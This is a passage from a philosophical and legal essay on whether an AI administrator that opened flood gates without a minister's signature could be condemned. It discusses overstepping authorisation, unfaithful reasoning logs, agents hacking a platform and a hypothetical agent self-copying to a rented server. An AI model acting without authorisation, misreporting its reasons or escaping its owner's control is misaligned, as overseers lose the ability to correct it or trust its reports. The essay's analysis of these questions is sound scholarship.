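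Keshet is right that randomness does not make a chooser, and few of his opponents would say that it does, but the rest of his argument is weaker. He allows that a physical process might realise genuine aboutness, so describing a system as a physical process is not enough to rule it out. A neuron-by-neuron description of the human minister would not mention commitments either. Keshet also relies on the fact that language models learn to predict text, but developers now train them further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and the flood system's tokens are causally connected to a river. He considers models that take in images and sound, and replies that their contact with the world remains limited. That may be true of the models he discusses, but it is a fact about how well they work and could change.

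Knowledge raises fewer philosophical difficulties if a court treats a system as knowing what its inputs contained. In the accurate-forecast variant, the AI administrator knew that the river was rising, that the statute required a signature and that people lived on the farmland. In the faulty-sensor variant, it received a false reading and did not know that the town was safe. It might still have been able to find out, for instance if a working gauge upstream contradicted the broken one.

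The system's written reasoning is poor evidence of why it opened the gates, though a court would probably turn to it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models by adding hints to the questions. In cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Developers have since replaced both models, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. But the risk is serious enough that O'Keefe and colleagues warn against inferring innocence from a written record that contains no guilty thoughts.

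In the flood case, the log might record the danger to the town as the reason for opening the gates when the actual cause was something nobody would accept as a justification, such as a learned habit of opening them whenever a call went unanswered. Rerunning the night with different inputs would be a better check than reading the log. People also misreport their own motives, but Duff's theory and Gross's demand for an honest admission both require a speaker whose stated reasons are at least usually connected to what moved it.

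### Whether the system has a will to condemn

Altehenger and colleagues make the most developed case that an AI system can be blameworthy. Their case covers only one kind of blame, which means judging an agent badly because of its conduct and disapproving of what it did. This kind of blame involves no resentment, and it does not imply that anyone should punish the agent or that the agent must explain itself.

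Altehenger and colleagues imagine a taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. On a dark and narrow lane he comes upon a man lying in the road. Stopping would take time and nobody is watching, so he drives over the man. People who call Travis ruthless are judging him correctly. Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also profit. It detects the man, calculates that driving over him is the most efficient option and that nobody will find out, and does so. If Travis deserves to be called ruthless because he is indifferent to the man's life, Altehenger and colleagues see no good reason to spare Tesber the same judgement.

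To answer the objection that a car is "indifferent" only as a figure of speech, they adopt a theory from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which people are blameworthy if a lack of desire for what is right or good explains what they did. A machine can lack that desire in the relevant way only if it is the kind of thing that has desires, so they go through the main theories of desire. If a desire is a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring something about, Tesber desires profit. If it is a state whose function is to cause such behaviour, a designer can give a machine one. On Arpaly and Schroeder's own theory, to desire something is to have a reward-based learning mechanism that treats signs of it as a reward, and reinforcement learning in machines closely fits that description. Only a theory that ties desire to feeling poses a problem for their argument, and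 even there, they say, nobody yet knows which physical systems can feel.

This argument is stronger than it may first appear, because anyone who denies that Tesber has desires on the ground that it cannot talk or reflect must also deny that animals and infants have them. Its weak point is the step from desires to character. A fox that kills hens presumably has desires but none for the right or the good, yet few people would condemn it as ruthless, as they would Travis. Travis seems blameworthy partly because he could have cared about the man and understood why he should. Altehenger and colleagues would say that this point about Travis's capacities belongs to a different kind of blame, and they point out that several philosophers hold psychopaths blameworthy in the sense they have in mind. Readers who think that psychopaths are dangerous but not blameworthy will not find this persuasive.

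It is also unclear whether these desires are the system's own. The developer trained the flood system to have its priorities, and the ministry could adjust them. People do not choose their upbringing either, so an agent is not excused merely because its values came from outside. But a director brought up to be cautious can examine his caution, and nobody can remove it overnight. In the example with the penalty for public rejection, the ministry made the system bolder by cutting the penalty from 200 points to 50. It would be odd to condemn the system for that boldness the next day. A system that examined its priorities and kept them despite pressure from its operators would have a stronger claim to own them, but it would be worrying to put such a system in charge of the gates.

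### Moral understanding and suffering

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides writers on machine morality into those who think a sufficiently complex functional organisation could make a system a moral agent and those who think current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness or moral understanding. The philosopher Carissa Véliz connects consciousness to moral understanding in *Moral zombies* (2021), where she argues that an agent cannot understand what it means to inflict pain unless it has felt some. In her view, the "values" of a system without feelings are only items on a list with numbers attached. This fairly describes a flood system that scores the town at 100 and the farmland at minus 30.

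Véliz's argument has some force against a theory like Duff's, in which the offender must come to see the wrong for what it was. But some wrongs may not involve pain. If the flood was wrong, it was wrong partly because a machine made a decision that belonged to an elected minister. A being that had never suffered, if it could understand anything, might understand that as well as anyone.

Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), ties responsibility to punishment instead. He argues that an agent can be morally responsible only if others could punish it, that punishment must make the agent suffer, and that it is hard to imagine punishment making a machine suffer. His main concern was what this means for the humans who send such machines to war. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reaches a similar view about present systems, arguing that there is no point in holding something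 responsible if the reactions of others cannot affect it, physically or mentally. The ability to be affected is necessary but not sufficient, since a dog can feel pain but nobody holds it morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

The chapter does not rule out machines that feel. It describes a scientist who replaces a person's nerve cells one by one with microchips that do exactly the same work, and raises the question of whether it would still be nonsense to say that something artificial could be in pain. At most, this shows that being made of silicon does not in itself prevent something from feeling pain. A language model does not reproduce the workings of a nervous system, so the thought experiment gives little reason to think that the flood system can suffer.

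Another challenge to Sparrow's premise is that an agent can deserve something nobody is able to give it. A murderer who dies before trial is no less guilty, and a man who feels no shame and has no fear of prison may be guiltier than most. Suffering seems to matter for whether condemnation can affect an agent. Whether it also matters for what the agent deserves depends on Véliz's claim that beings without feelings cannot understand wrongs. If true, that claim would be enough, without Sparrow's premise, to show that such beings cannot deserve condemnation.

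In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders separated accountability from responsibility. They argued that a program can be the accountable source of a moral harm, without being responsible in the sense that invites blame, if it interacts with its surroundings, changes its state without outside prompting and adapts its own rules. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) treats this as compatible with its own view that humans can and must take responsibility for machines that cannot. Floridi and Sanders's account therefore does not support condemning the flood system, although they are often presented in this debate as defenders of machine morality. On their account, identifying the system as the source of the harm gives people a reason to correct or remove it.

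Daniel Tigard goes further and argues, as Altehenger and colleagues report, that AI systems can be blameworthy in a sense tied to answerability. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), being answerable for an act does not lead to blame if the answer justifies or excuses the act. Tigard has also suggested that learning systems might come to adjust their behaviour in response to blame. Both of Tigard's ideas could be useful to the farmers, who want to know why the gates opened and want the system to do better next time. But an answer counts only if it gives the reasons on which the system acted, and the tests of models' stated reasons cast doubt on whether it would.

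### The comparison with companies and states

People condemn companies, and courts convict them, even though companies have no feelings. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List argues from this that consciousness cannot be a condition of responsibility. On his account, an entity is an agent if it has states that represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. A company can meet these conditions through its boards and procedures, and a machine can meet them too. List and Philip Pettit had earlier proposed three conditions, none of which mentions feeling, under which a group is fit to be held responsible: it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgements about right and wrong, and controls what it does.

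The comparison with companies shows that a target of condemnation need not be a conscious individual, but it is less helpful in explaining what condemning a machine would accomplish. When the public condemns a water company, its directors and staff hear of it. Some feel ashamed, and some can explain what went wrong or change how the company works. The company's capacity to respond to moral criticism is made up largely of theirs. The AI administrator has no members through whom it could respond. It would have to do by itself what a company does through people, including forming judgements about right and wrong, and Keshet and Véliz dispute whether it can.

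O'Keefe and colleagues draw a more modest lesson from companies. Courts attribute intentions to companies, despite long-standing philosophical doubts, because it is useful to distinguish those that did wrong knowingly from those that did not. Courts could do the same for machines. But the usefulness of this practice does not show that companies or machines deserve condemnation, and anyone who doubts that companies do could use List's comparison to doubt that AI systems do either. In the flood case, the ministry is a group agent that could be condemned whether or not the AI system can be, and it has members, duties and the power to change the system.

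### Which thing Parliament would condemn

Even if an AI system had every capacity that blame requires, Parliament would still have to say what it was condemning, because "the AI administrator" could refer to several things. It could mean the developer's trained model, which may run in many places at once, or the one running copy that opened the gates. It could also mean that copy together with the instructions, stored records and software tools that the ministry supplied, since different instructions might have led it to keep the gates shut. By the time Parliament votes, the developer may have replaced the model with a later version.

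Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, describes a coordinating program, or "wrapper", that sends a language model an account of the situation. The model returns text and proposed instructions for tools, and retains no memory of the exchange. The wrapper then decides whether to carry out the instructions. Burgess holds that the wrapper is responsible for acting on the model's advice, however bad, because it did not have to take it, and that the wrapper's owner bears the ultimate responsibility. People's intuitions seem to be similar. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that when an experiment split an AI system into a language model and an agentic part, participants judged the agentic part to be more of a cause.

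This helps in tracing causes, but it directs condemnation at the wrapper, which is a poor candidate because it may be a simple program that passes on nearly every instruction it receives. If any part of the system understands the flood statute or what 200 farms are worth, it is the model, which cannot open a gate. The best candidate is therefore the whole system as the ministry had installed it that night, much as people condemn a director and not his hand or his memory.

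Deciding which copies of a model to condemn is a harder problem. If Parliament condemns the trained model, its verdict also covers copies that run other rivers and have never opened a gate unlawfully. Those copies would have done the same given the same readings, but people ordinarily condemn an agent only for what it did. If Parliament condemns only the copy that opened the gates, that copy may cease to exist when somebody restarts the computer. O'Keefe expects courts to need new doctrines for deciding when several instances of a model count as one actor. A legislature could settle the matter by registering each AI administrator under a number, with its model, instructions and records, and treating every successor under that number as the same legal actor.

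A court could use registration to determine where to send its judgement, but registration would not make a retrained successor guilty of what its predecessor did. A human official who has changed since the flood still remembers that night, or at least lived through it, while a new model registered under the old number might have only a file about it.

### The accurate forecast and the faulty sensor

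In the accurate-forecast variant, the AI administrator knew the relevant facts and controlled the gates. The statute probably did not bind it under present law, though a legislature could change that. The remaining question is about its will. Even on Altehenger and colleagues' theory, the most favourable to blaming machines, critics would need to show that indifference explains the flooding. They might say the system gave too little weight to the farmers or to the minister's authority. But it tried to reach the minister first and acted to save a town, which looks more like regard for the right things than Tesber's disregard of a man in the road. If Parliament still thinks the gates should have stayed shut, it can condemn the act. To condemn the system as well, it would need evidence from reruns, for example that the system would have flooded the farmland just as readily with 2,000 people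 on it.

In the faulty sensor case, the act was wrong and nothing can justify it, but an operator with no reason to doubt the gauge would probably have an excuse. A machine should have the same excuse, even if people are more tempted to condemn somebody. The case is different if the system had a conflicting reading from a second gauge and disregarded it. People would call a director who did that careless, because he could have attended to the danger and did not bother to. The AI administrator could instead be described as having handled conflicting data badly and needing repair. That description is safer for now, because it is doubtful whether current systems act for reasons of their own or understand what a flood does to people. It also directs attention to whoever tested the system before the ministry connected it to the gates.

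## What condemning a machine could consist of

If Parliament sets these doubts aside and votes to condemn the flood system, it then has to do something to the system. Most of the options are things engineers already do to machines that nobody blames.

For example, in September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found problems with how well the model kept to the scope of a task and asked for authorisation before certain actions. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points or in how it described its work to users. Opening the gates without the minister's signature is much the same kind of failure. Withholding the model was a drastic response, but Jain was describing a product that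 fell below a standard, and nobody accused the model of anything.

Repair, unlike condemnation, does not require anyone to call the act wrong or hold it against an agent. The ministry could thoroughly repair the machine, so that it is less likely to cause another flood that nobody signed for, and fully compensate the farmers for the damage, without condemning anyone.

### Removal, retraining and deletion

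The ministry could remove the system from office by disconnecting it from the gates and replacing it with human staff or another system. People take a minister's dismissal as a judgement because ministers who have done nothing wrong usually stay. But agencies replace software all the time, often only because a newer version has come out, so the public would learn very little from the flood system's disconnection unless Parliament explained the reason. If the replacement forecast the river less well, the people living beside the river would be at greater risk of flooding.

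Retraining is the most direct way to change the system's behavior. The developer would adjust the model until, in reruns of that night, it kept the gates shut unless it had a signature. But the procedure is the same whether or not anyone did wrong, and Parliament might want it even after approving the flood. Retraining also doesn't involve the persuasion that Duff expects of punishment, and it may cost the developer nothing if its contract lets it charge the ministry for the work.

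A court could order the change, but it would have to decide whom to order. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey 2019) points out that courts are used to ordering people and companies and punishing disobedience as contempt, and that ordering a robot to abstain from something will often be far from simple. In the flood case, the court would in practice order the ministry to have the system changed, and the ministry would be in contempt if the change wasn't made.

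Deletion looks most like punishment, and Lemley and Casey have called it the "robot death penalty". But if the ministry deletes only its own copy, the developer still has the model and can reinstall it. If the developer has to delete the model everywhere, every other agency that uses it loses it too, including those whose copies never broke a law. Deletion also destroys evidence, because engineers need the system that opened the gates to rerun that night's events. In the built-in-bypass variant, the officials who configured the system might therefore welcome its deletion.

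### A public finding and a record for later systems

A court, an inquiry or Parliament could instead name the system in a public finding and declare that it did wrong. Among the measures considered here, this comes closest to pure condemnation, and it costs almost nothing. Its audience would be the farmers, the public and other agencies. The ministry could also feed the finding to the system, but any apology the system produced would prove little.

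A more ambitious proposal is to keep a permanent record of the verdict and train later systems on it. A model trained on many documents that describe unsigned flooding as wrong should become more likely to write that it is wrong. The model might still open the gates, which engineers could test by running it through a simulation of the night of the flood. A single resolution would have little effect among the huge amount of other training text, so the developer would have to include it deliberately and probably repeat it in many forms. The record could also backfire, because a vivid account of a system that opened the gates and saved a town gives later systems an example to follow.

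Human officials learn from such records too. An American captain who read about George Little's years of liability could picture the same thing happening to him. A later flood system would have nothing comparable to lose, so for it the record would work as an instruction. Parliament can write that instruction directly and require developers to train systems on it, without first finding a culprit.

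### Making the system pay

A system can pay the farmers from its own assets only if the law allows it to own any. The law would usually do this by granting it legal personhood, the status of holding rights or duties in one's own name. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, report that more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. The European Union has not created electronic personhood.

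Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, which also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a study based on legislative history and conversations with state representatives, finds that legislators used genetics to decide what counts as a person, so an embryo qualifies and an AI system does not. They were not judging whether letting machines own money would help the people those machines harm. These laws would be an obstacle to prosecuting the flood system as a legal person. They would not obviously stop a legislature from passing a resolution condemning it, since a legislature can name something in a resolution without making it a person.

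In 2017, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that people could use an AI system with legal personality to shield themselves from the consequences of their own conduct. This is the main practical objection to personhood, and *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima and colleagues, 2021) also records it.

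The collapse of the International Tin Council in 1985 shows how such a shield can work. A group of states had set up the council to manage the world tin market, and the council borrowed heavily. When the price of tin fell, the council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords held that the creditors had lent to the council and not to its members.

The same thing could happen to the farmers. Suppose the flood did £40 million of damage, and the ministry had given its AI administrator legal personality and an account holding £5 million. If the system alone were liable, each of the 200 farms would receive £25,000 on average for a loss of £200,000. The ministry would not have to pay the remaining £35 million, and could say that the party responsible had paid everything it had.

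Waltermann replies that the law can hold an AI system and the humans around it responsible together, so no one need escape responsibility. That is correct, but only if someone writes the law that way in advance. Once a statute makes the ministry liable for whatever the system cannot pay, the system's account does little except make some money available quickly, which an ordinary compensation fund could also do. Abbott and Sarch suggest a fund modelled on the American programme for people injured by vaccines, which is financed by a tax on vaccines and pays without proof of fault.

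The argument for giving machines assets is stronger when nobody owns the machine. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, observes that the state knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that two American senators announced in October 2026, would also make the companies behind AI agents liable when those agents hack other people's systems. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute and therefore has a stake in the debate, asks what would happen if an agent copied itself to a rented server and controlled its own funds. Lopez acknowledges that nobody has documented such an agent. Taking its money might stop it, because it would need the money to rent the server. The flood system has an owner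 and buys nothing, so emptying its account would not affect it.

The table compares the measures as they would apply to the flood system.

| Measure | Main audience | Who bears the cost | States that a wrong was done? | Changes future conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public finding | Victims, the public, other agencies | Almost nobody | Yes | Only if people act on it |
| Removal from office | The ministry, which carries it out | Residents, if the replacement is worse | Only if someone gives that reason | Yes, at these gates |
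| Retraining | The developer's engineers | The ministry | No | Yes, if reruns confirm it |
| Deletion | The ministry or the developer | The ministry, or every user of the model | Only if someone gives that reason | Yes, unless the replacement behaves the same way |
| Record used in training | Later systems and their developers | The developer, slightly | Yes | Uncertain |
| Payment from its own assets | The farmers | Taxpayers, who funded the account | Only with a finding of fault | No |

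Most measures that change conduct don't include a declaration of wrongdoing, and such a declaration does little by itself to change conduct. A criminal conviction formally combines the two, and Parliament could also combine them, for example by publishing a finding of wrongdoing and then ordering the system's deletion because of it.

### Convicting an AI system of a crime

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy is the best-known defender of convicting machines. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy 2010) sets out three models. Under perpetration via another, a person uses the AI system as an instrument and is guilty of what it does. The natural-probable-consequence model covers programmers and users who did not intend the offence but should have foreseen it. Only the direct liability model makes the system itself the offender. The officials in the built-in-bypass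 variant fit the first model fairly well, since they set up a machine to do what they could not lawfully do themselves. A court could convict them without deciding anything about the machine.

Hallevy argues that an entity that meets every element of an offence should be directly liable, whatever kind of entity it is. He points out that the law already convicts companies.

Abbott and Sarch took up the idea in 2019, focusing on what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which a machine does something criminal and no identifiable person is criminally to blame. They imagine a program that buys course materials for Harvard students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, which kills some of the students. They assume that the programmers and the university had taken reasonable care. The faulty-sensor flood could be such a case if everyone had maintained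 the gauge properly.

Punishing the machine could have two benefits. The first is deterrence. Developers and owners who stood to lose a valuable product might take more care, though other AI systems would not be frightened. The threat would deter a company selling the system more than a ministry, which makes no profit from flood gates and would replace the system with public money. Fining the developer would also achieve the same result without putting the machine on trial. The second benefit is expressive, because by convicting the machine a court could officially tell victims that what happened to them was wrong.

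Abbott and Sarch then ask whether this would be punishment at all. Hart defined punishment as involving pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant", and they accept that AI systems feel nothing. They reply that "normally" allows for exceptions. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, wanted to go to prison, but imprisoning him was still punishment. They add that deletion might set back an AI system's interests even if it feels nothing, in the thin sense in which drought is bad for a plant. Feinberg denied that plants have interests of their own, and on his view deleting a program would deprive it of nothing. Breivik is also an imperfect comparison, because he lost his freedom whether he minded or not, and it is hard to name anything that the flood system has and would lose.

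Abbott and Sarch conclude that there is a coherent case for punishing AI, but that the drawbacks are too great. A court would need to treat the system as a legal person and either invent a mental state for it or do without one. A trial could encourage people to see AI systems as equal to humans, and systems that began with only duties might gradually acquire rights, as American companies have. Abbott and Sarch would prefer new duties for people, including a "Responsible Person" for each AI system who could be prosecuted for failing to supervise it properly. They warn against choosing a junior employee to take the blame, so in the flood agency the post should go to someone senior enough to have refused to connect the system to the gates.

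### What victims want from it

None of this would satisfy a farmer who wants somebody punished for what happened. In *Revenge against Robots*, Mulligan (2018) asks readers to imagine a driver who injures a pedestrian and walks away, while a charity covers all the pedestrian's losses. The pedestrian receives more money than a lawsuit would have produced, but may still feel that something is missing. Mulligan calls the missing element satisfaction, the restoration of the victim's standing in relation to the person who did the harm. She argues that when an autonomous robot does the harm, victims may need to take revenge on the robot itself to get satisfaction.

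Her evidence supports a public finding better than it supports revenge. She reports research in which people found revenge satisfying when the offender understood that he was suffering because of what he had done. A flood system could write that it understood this, but the farmers would have little reason to believe it. She also notes that people who tell their story in court tend to feel better about the outcome, even when they receive less money, and that courts sometimes award token damages because the plaintiff mostly wants the judgment. In 2017, Taylor Swift won a symbolic one dollar from a radio presenter who had groped her. A judge could hear the farmers and rule that the ministry had wronged them, and this might satisfy them as well as condemning the machine would.

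Lima and colleagues measured how much people want to punish machines. They recruited 3,315 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about an offence in medicine or in war. The offender was an AI program, a robot or a human, assigned at random, and was either supervised or completely autonomous. On a four-point scale from 0 to 3, participants' desire to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. They wanted to punish the machines even though they rated the machines' awareness of what they were doing at only 0.54.

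The participants who had read about a machine doubted that punishing it would achieve retribution (an average of −0.89 on a five-point scale from −2 to 2) or deter it (−0.75). They were more hopeful that it could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), without which machines could not pay compensation. A second study of 244 people, chosen to match the US population, supported these findings.

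Participants disagreed more than the averages suggest. The ratings for punishing machines had a standard deviation of 1.28 on a scale whose ends were only three points apart, so many participants must have been close to one end or the other. Some may also have chosen a level of punishment mainly because the questionnaire asked for one. For the flood case, the most useful result is that participants who thought machines could reform were no keener to punish them than those who did not. People do not seem to have had retraining in mind when they asked for punishment, so a ministry that retrained the flood system and announced that justice had been done might fail to satisfy the public.

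Later research casts doubt on whether punishing a machine would satisfy people. In a series of experiments reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam also found that people see machines as capable of wrongdoing and punish them for it, but that punishing a machine gives people less sense of justice than punishing a human. This counts against Mulligan's proposal. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's treatment of AI fails to meet public expectations, and they call for more research on what victims want. No experiment has yet studied how real victims of an AI system respond to a real finding against it.

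### Pigs, carts, ships and companies

Courts have a long history of condemning defendants that could not understand them. In 1457 a court at Savigny in Burgundy tried a sow for killing a five-year-old boy and had her hanged. Her six piglets had blood on them, but the court did not convict them because nobody could prove that they had helped. Their owner refused to vouch for their future behaviour, so they went to the local noblewoman as ownerless property. Church courts also summoned rats and insects that had eaten crops. The French lawyer Bartholomew Chassenée is said to have defended the rats of Autun by arguing that they could not travel safely to court because of the cats. His argument, which may have been a joke, relied on the assumption that a summons is addressed to somebody who could obey it.

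Hanging the sow removed a dangerous animal, but its owner could have done that by slaughtering it. The trial added a public judgement, addressed to the villagers rather than the sow, that the boy's death mattered. Mulligan cites a study of such trials for the idea that courts create an agreed account of what happened. An inquest into the death could have given the villagers the same account.

Under English law, an object that caused a person's death, such as a cart or a millwheel, became a "deodand", and its owner forfeited it or its value to the Crown or to a local lord with the right to collect it. Inquest juries fixed the sum. In December 1841 a Great Western train ran into a landslip at Sonning, killing passengers in its open wagons, and a jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the train. Only the company could understand this penalty. The bereaved had no right to the money. In 1846 Parliament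 abolished deodands and, in their place, gave families the right to sue for compensation when someone's fault had caused a death.

For ships, the word "condemn" has a technical meaning. When Captain Little brought in the *Flying Fish*, he wanted an admiralty court to condemn her, which would have transferred her to new owners. American courts sometimes went further and treated the ship as the offender. In 1844 the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the brig *Malek Adhel* because her captain had attacked other vessels, although her owners had known nothing about the attacks and kept their cargo. Proceedings against a ship didn't require anyone to believe that it was morally at fault. They let courts reach property when the owners were abroad or hard to find, and they gave owners a reason to choose their captains carefully.

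Both practices worked by taking something from its owner. They are a poor model for the flood case because the state already owns the AI administrator. If a court forfeited the system to the state, it would only move from one part of the government to another, and the ministry might reasonably request its return.

Companies are different because a court that convicts one is addressing its directors and staff. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld the federal conviction of a railway company, which Abbott and Sarch describe as the first federal case of its kind. A company's fine still falls largely on shareholders who did nothing wrong. Abbott and Sarch discuss a proposal to recover the money from the bonuses of managers who contributed to the crime, which would bring the penalty closer to the people who deserve it. Anyone who appeared in court for the flood system would come from the ministry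 or the developer, and both would have reasons to want the machine blamed.

### The resolution

Parliament could pass a resolution on the flood declaring that the gates should not have been opened without the minister's order. The resolution could also state that the AI administrator did wrong by opening them, and that Parliament holds it responsible.

From the second sentence, the farmers would learn that no official gave the order that night. That is worth knowing, but an inquiry can establish it without calling the machine a wrongdoer. The sentence would not change how the system behaves, because only an instruction to the ministry or the developer would do that. Some farmers might find it satisfying to hear the system condemned by name, although the experiments suggest they would find it less satisfying than the condemnation of a person.

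The sentence's accuracy would also vary. In the accurate-forecast variant, Parliament's best reason for condemning the act is that the choice belonged to the minister, but it would be strange to hold that against a machine her own ministry had connected to the gates. In the faulty-sensor variant, the sentence would suggest that the system had ignored a warning when there may not have been one. With the built-in bypass, the sentence would be seriously misleading, because the ministry had made the decision beforehand.

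The case for condemning a machine could become stronger one day, if a system could understand the censure and accept it as its own. Until then, Parliament would do more good by replacing the second sentence with an order for the minister to report within three months on who connected the system to the gates, what they knew about it and what she has changed since.

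## The argument that no one is left to blame

The minister's report to Parliament might not turn up a wrongdoer. Suppose that the developer trained the system carefully, the ministry tested it, the minister was under anaesthetic and the operator had no reason to doubt the forecast. All of them could truthfully say that they never chose to flood the farms. If the machine does not deserve condemnation either, Parliament has a wrong and nobody to hold it against. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and the argument that AI systems can create one goes like this:

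1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning system decides what to do, no human controls or can foresee what it does in a particular case.
3. The system does not deserve blame either.
4. Therefore, when the system does harm, nobody deserves blame for it.

In a responsibility gap, even an inquiry that discovered everything about the night of the flood would find nobody to blame. This differs from an unsolved case, in which someone is to blame but remains unidentified. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a walker who steps in chewing gum and will never find the person who dropped it.

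### Why learning machines are different

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He begins with ordinary machines, whose makers describe their behavior in an operating manual. An operator who follows the manual can predict what the machine will do and so takes over responsibility for it. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody has enough control, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole because a sandstorm hides the ground and radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. In such cases, Matthias says, society blames no one and shares the cost through taxes or insurance.

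No manual can list everything that a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic in an office tower by trial and error and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted this particular wait, and a system that learns this way will inevitably make some errors. Matthias adds that people cannot supervise a machine that works too fast for them or knows more than they do. The flood operator had both problems, since he had only minutes and depended on the system's own readings.

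Matthias treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, since only blame requires fault. His lift keeps learning while it runs, whereas developers usually fix a language model's parameters before release. That lets engineers test the same model that will run the gates. As Matthias points out, they cannot read what a neural network has learned, but they can observe what it tends to do. Before the public had used GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's tests found that the model had problems with asking for authorisation. A developer who has seen such a result cannot later call an unauthorised act unforeseeable.

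In 2004, Matthias already accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Robot war crimes and the wish for retribution

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied the argument to war. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The officer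 who launched the aircraft took a risk, like an officer who fires artillery knowing that shells can land off target. But a shell does not choose its target, and Sparrow thinks blaming the officer becomes less fair as the machine chooses more for itself. He also rules out holding the machine responsible, because he doubts anyone could make it suffer.

Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines, but Sparrow treats the gap as a reason not to use them, at least in war. He says that killing people when nobody can answer for their deaths treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes his paper as the fullest development of the objection that such machines leave nobody to punish. The families of the two people who died in the flood could make the same complaint,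 and their case would be stronger because their own government's machine opened the gates.

Sparrow supports his argument with the case of child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, so the officer who armed the child does not fully control what happens, but the child is too young to bear full responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the same case to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that most people would blame the officer. They probably would, but arming a child is wrong whatever the child then does. Connecting a well-tested flood system to the gates is not obviously wrong, so the officer's guilt does not settle whether the ministry is guilty.

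In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher added a psychological problem, which he called the retribution gap. After a serious harm, people want to see somebody punished, but if a machine did it, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. People may still want it, and Danaher warned that they may look for a scapegoat. Sætra (2021), in *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action*, is less troubled. He follows Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, for whom punishment exists to correct behaviour and create good incentives, never to satisfy a desire for retribution. On this view, a government need worry about that desire only if it threatens public order. That is a reasonable rule for setting sentences, but it leaves open whether anybody deserves punishment, which the farmers may want to know.

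### Four gaps in public office

Blame is not the only thing that can go missing when a machine decides. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, credit Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci with distinguishing different kinds of responsibility gap. In 2021 those two philosophers described four:

- Culpability gap: no human can fairly take the blame for what the system did. This is the gap that Matthias and Sparrow have in mind.
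- Moral accountability gap: people who work with the system can no longer explain, to others or to themselves, how their own conduct led to the result.
- Public accountability gap: citizens cannot get an explanation of a decision from the public body that made it.
- Active responsibility gap: the people who build and use the system do not know their duties to prevent harm, or are not able or motivated to carry them out.

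When the wrongdoer holds public office, the public accountability gap matters at least as much as the culpability gap, because officials owe citizens an explanation whether or not they are at fault. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* compares two loan applicants. One is refused by a human adviser and can ask for reasons, dispute them and complain to a supervisor. The other is refused by a computer and may not learn the reasons or know whom to petition. A farmer who depends on a flood agency has even less recourse, because he cannot switch to another agency the way a loan applicant can try another bank.

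Either gap can occur without the other. The built-in-bypass variant has no culpability gap, but if the officials who configured the system hide the settings, the public will not learn why the gates opened. In the faulty-sensor variant, an inquiry could trace the flood to one corroded wire and still find that everybody had been careful. Parliament can deal with concealment by requiring the ministry to publish the log and answer questions, but it cannot make someone guilty who acted carefully.

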